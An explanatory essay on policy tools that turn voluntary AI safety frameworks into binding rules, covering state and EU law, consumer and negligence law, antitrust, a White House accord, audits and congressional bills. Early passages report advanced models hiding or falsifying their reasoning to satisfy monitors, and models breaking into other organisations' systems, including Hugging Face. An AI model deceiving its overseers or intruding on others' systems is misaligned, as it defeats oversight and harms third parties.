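### Models that may never go on sale

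By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These people said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

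Launch decisions depend on tests, and researchers have often checked a model's behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a manager could follow every step of the launch process and still approve a dangerous model.

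Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. The sources were anonymous and Mills did not survey staff, so the report cannot show how many employees share these fears, but it is good evidence that the disagreement is serious.

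One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports that view because it came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing this kind of training.

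Companies would still face commercial pressure if they kept a model internal. Mills describes how they might sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the underlying model. A developer could then earn money from a system it considered too dangerous to release, while outside researchers would have less opportunity to examine it.

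## What makes a voluntary standard binding

A promise binds a company when an outsider can find out that the company broke it and can penalize the company for doing so. Legislatures have begun to set this up for safety frameworks. Courts, auditors, insurers and customers can sometimes do this without a new law, and rival companies can try to hold one another to an agreement.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

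California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

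| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
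| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI expected almost $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, or about $1 million every 53 minutes. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by delaying a launch for a week to run the tests it promised, and the state has a 50% chance of proving that the company skipped them. With a $1 million fine, each violation charged would cost the company $500,000 on average, so the state would have to bring 40 such charges to cancel out the gain. Stelling and colleagues note that the legal meaning of "violation" is unclear, so a week of skipped tests could count as one violation or many.

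The European fines are much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model and order the company to withdraw it. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on 29 September he served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. The lawsuit, which the department announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

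Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a model can break into another company's computers without it counting as one. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

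### The incentive to promise less

Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to write a weaker one. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of testing before each major release, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test for three weeks. The public is equally safe with either, but only the developer that promised six weeks has clearly broken its framework.

The incentive to limit precise commitments affects honest companies too. A company that makes 40 such commitments, each with a 5% chance of being broken by accident in a given year, should expect two violations a year. With ten commitments it should expect one every two years, so a cautious lawyer would recommend ten.

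Vague wording was common before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. The law gives companies less reason to replace those phrases with firm ones.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the two are connected, because Anthropic gave other reasons and had already published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025. But having separate documents lets a company put the legal minimum in the one the state enforces and keep its more ambitious promises in a policy the state may not be able to enforce.

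Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise little by setting a minimum. The EU code requires measurable tiers of risk, so a company that signs it and then writes a vague framework has failed to comply. California's law mostly lists the subjects a framework must address, but it also requires companies to publish their reasons for any material change and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even a company that promises little therefore risks breaking the law if it falsely tells the public that it has the danger under control.

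### Employees who report violations

Employees can often see whether a company ran a test or ignored the result, while an attorney general cannot see this from outside. On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported, based partly on internal emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out a product engineer who notices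 a skipped test, or a contractor who attacks models to find their weaknesses.

California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. This protection helps if a company has violated its framework, but much less if the framework allows a serious danger.

### Broken promises as deception

Consumer law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the 2023 commitments would help the FTC because the promised testing and reporting would produce documents it could use as evidence.

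Online privacy provides a precedent. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the FTC can treat a false privacy promise as deception. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 settlement over its privacy promises. The earlier settlement mattered because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Many privacy policies now promise very little, which is consistent with companies' incentive to promise less.

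Safety frameworks would be harder to enforce this way. A company that wrote "may consider" has said almost nothing that could turn out to be false. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, most of whom have probably never read a safety framework, and it would have to be willing to bring the case. Duball observes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. However, states have their own consumer laws, and California's accusation that OpenAI misled the public is of this general kind.

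### Industry custom in court

People harmed by a company can sue for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Courts consider what other companies do when deciding what was reasonable, but they can find that a common practice was unreasonable.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 lost some of them in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

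In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Hand compared the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

For example, suppose that isolating a training system from the internet costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by 3 percentage points. Isolation would then prevent $30 million of expected harm, more than it costs, so under this test a developer that left the system connected would be negligent even if all its rivals had done the same.

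A de facto standard can raise what courts expect by showing that a precaution is practical. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If several rivals do the same, a developer that still trains with live access will struggle to argue that removing it is too expensive or technically impossible.

The same process can lower expectations. If most developers drop a safeguard, each can point to the others, and an injured person has to persuade a jury that the whole industry was careless. *The T.J. Hooper* allows that argument, but it is easier to win when the missing precaution is as cheap and familiar as the radio in that case. Competitor-contingent clauses add to the difficulty because one company's retreat can lead others to lower their safeguards, which changes the evidence of what is customary.

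Negligence law applies only after someone has suffered harm, and a victim may not be able to trace that harm to one model. Some plaintiffs will therefore prefer other laws. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by saying its models acted autonomously.

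### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could also bind one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September 2026, though none of their statements set a speed. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m.

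Amodei attached conditions to most of the plan. He wanted the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies were nine months ahead, for instance, a delay of more than nine months would let Chinese developers overtake them.

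In his essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He expected an agreement to test models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still.

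Amodei attached no conditions to one part of the plan, a promise to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

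Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an agreement to restrict supply, which American antitrust law forbids among competitors. Judging from the public statements alone, their case looks weak, because executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything, and courts do not treat similar behaviour by itself as proof of an agreement.

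A real agreement to slow down would be much riskier for the companies, because good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because rivals could also use them to delay safeguards. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, a case they settled without admitting guilt.

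An agreement on shared tests or minimum safeguards is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI, because it leaves them free to compete on everything else. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company that slows down alone, as OpenAI did in August, needs neither an exemption nor guidance.

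### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the companies made a joint promise of a different kind, with the president as a signatory. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

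1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that separately assesses whether the controls work.
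4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all these groups and oversees the response.

The passage on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

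The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the work and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

The administration's case for self-regulation is partly practical. Trump said that frontier models are very complex and very hard for outsiders to "get into", and that existing agencies can catch people who misuse them. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) had made another argument, in support of the 2023 promises, that governments and companies can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws.

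Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. About three months before the accord, AI executives had proposed an international standards body to the G7. Wheeler responded in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments and civil society should help write the standards, which should cover companies' conduct as well as their technology. He also called for enforcement because, he argued, voluntary compliance makes a standard "only a suggestion".

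Wheeler's argument is stronger. The complexity of the models is a good reason to use expert inspectors, but not a reason to spare companies that fail an inspection from penalties. The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. It covers audits and board oversight, which earlier assessments found companies had neglected, and a company that never hires an auditor will have visibly broken its promise.

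### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company can satisfy the accord's third layer with a rigorous audit or a weak one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might accept a task too narrow to cover the main dangers. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, publish their methods and the limits of their work, and submit to independent review. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies.

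Even with disclosure, the developer still pays the auditor. If the developer can also choose its auditor and replace one that is too strict, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the work. A regulator could remove much of that pressure by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from fees collected from all developers. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would see much more than a visiting auditor, but they would also depend on the company for continued access.

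Insurers have a financial reason to inspect their customers. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, an insurer has to charge at least $5 million a year to cover it. A safeguard that halved the risk would save $2.5 million a year, so the developer would gain by adopting it if it cost less than that. A poor rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can raise a nuclear operator's premiums in the same way. Insurers have much less experience pricing AI risks, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some may refuse to offer cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

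Desai describes a joint service from the main American accountants' body and AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents. It combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

Business customers can make a developer's promise binding by writing it into a contract, so that the developer owes them money if it breaks the promise. But customers mostly use contracts to protect themselves, and an important customer can also press a developer to abandon a commitment, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

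Investors can sue a company that misleads them about its risks, which encourages frank warnings. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Such a warning helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits but does not reduce the danger to everybody else.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

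| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards, so enforcement would rest on the evaluations and the power to block models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

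Approval before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which came from an unreleased model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule targets this kind of harm. But most of the proposal's measures would not start for 18 months, and the draft had only one Republican backer. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord.

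### The risk of fixing the wrong rules

Laws are hard to change, so a binding rule can preserve a bad early guess. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as a dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way through, because companies design their own practices, the state checks their claims, and the evidence from those checks informs later laws. (Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

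The Hugging Face case shows the danger of writing a bad guess into law. California wrote its definition of a critical incident in 2025, and within a year the definition did not cover the kind of accident that made AI safety a national issue. Definitions based on computing power can also miss a dangerous model that a company trained unusually efficiently. But these are reasons to update the law, and they apply equally to voluntary promises. Without SB 53, California would have been in a weaker position and had no more flexibility.

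Binding rules can also favour large companies. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Sacks draws on this worry when he accuses companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for their own benefit. SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties through a revenue threshold, which answers much of the objection about cost. Large companies can still influence the rules, as they did when SB 53 was before the legislature.

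A narrow law could limit both problems. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes restricting safety standards to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. It also warns that a new law would achieve little if the government could still use export controls as a "kill switch", as it did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Without a clear statute, companies may face sudden, unpredictable orders rather than regulate themselves.

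A rule can also bind companies even if no statute spells out every detail. Wheeler cites bank capital requirements, which an international committee writes and national regulators enforce. The current version is Basel III.
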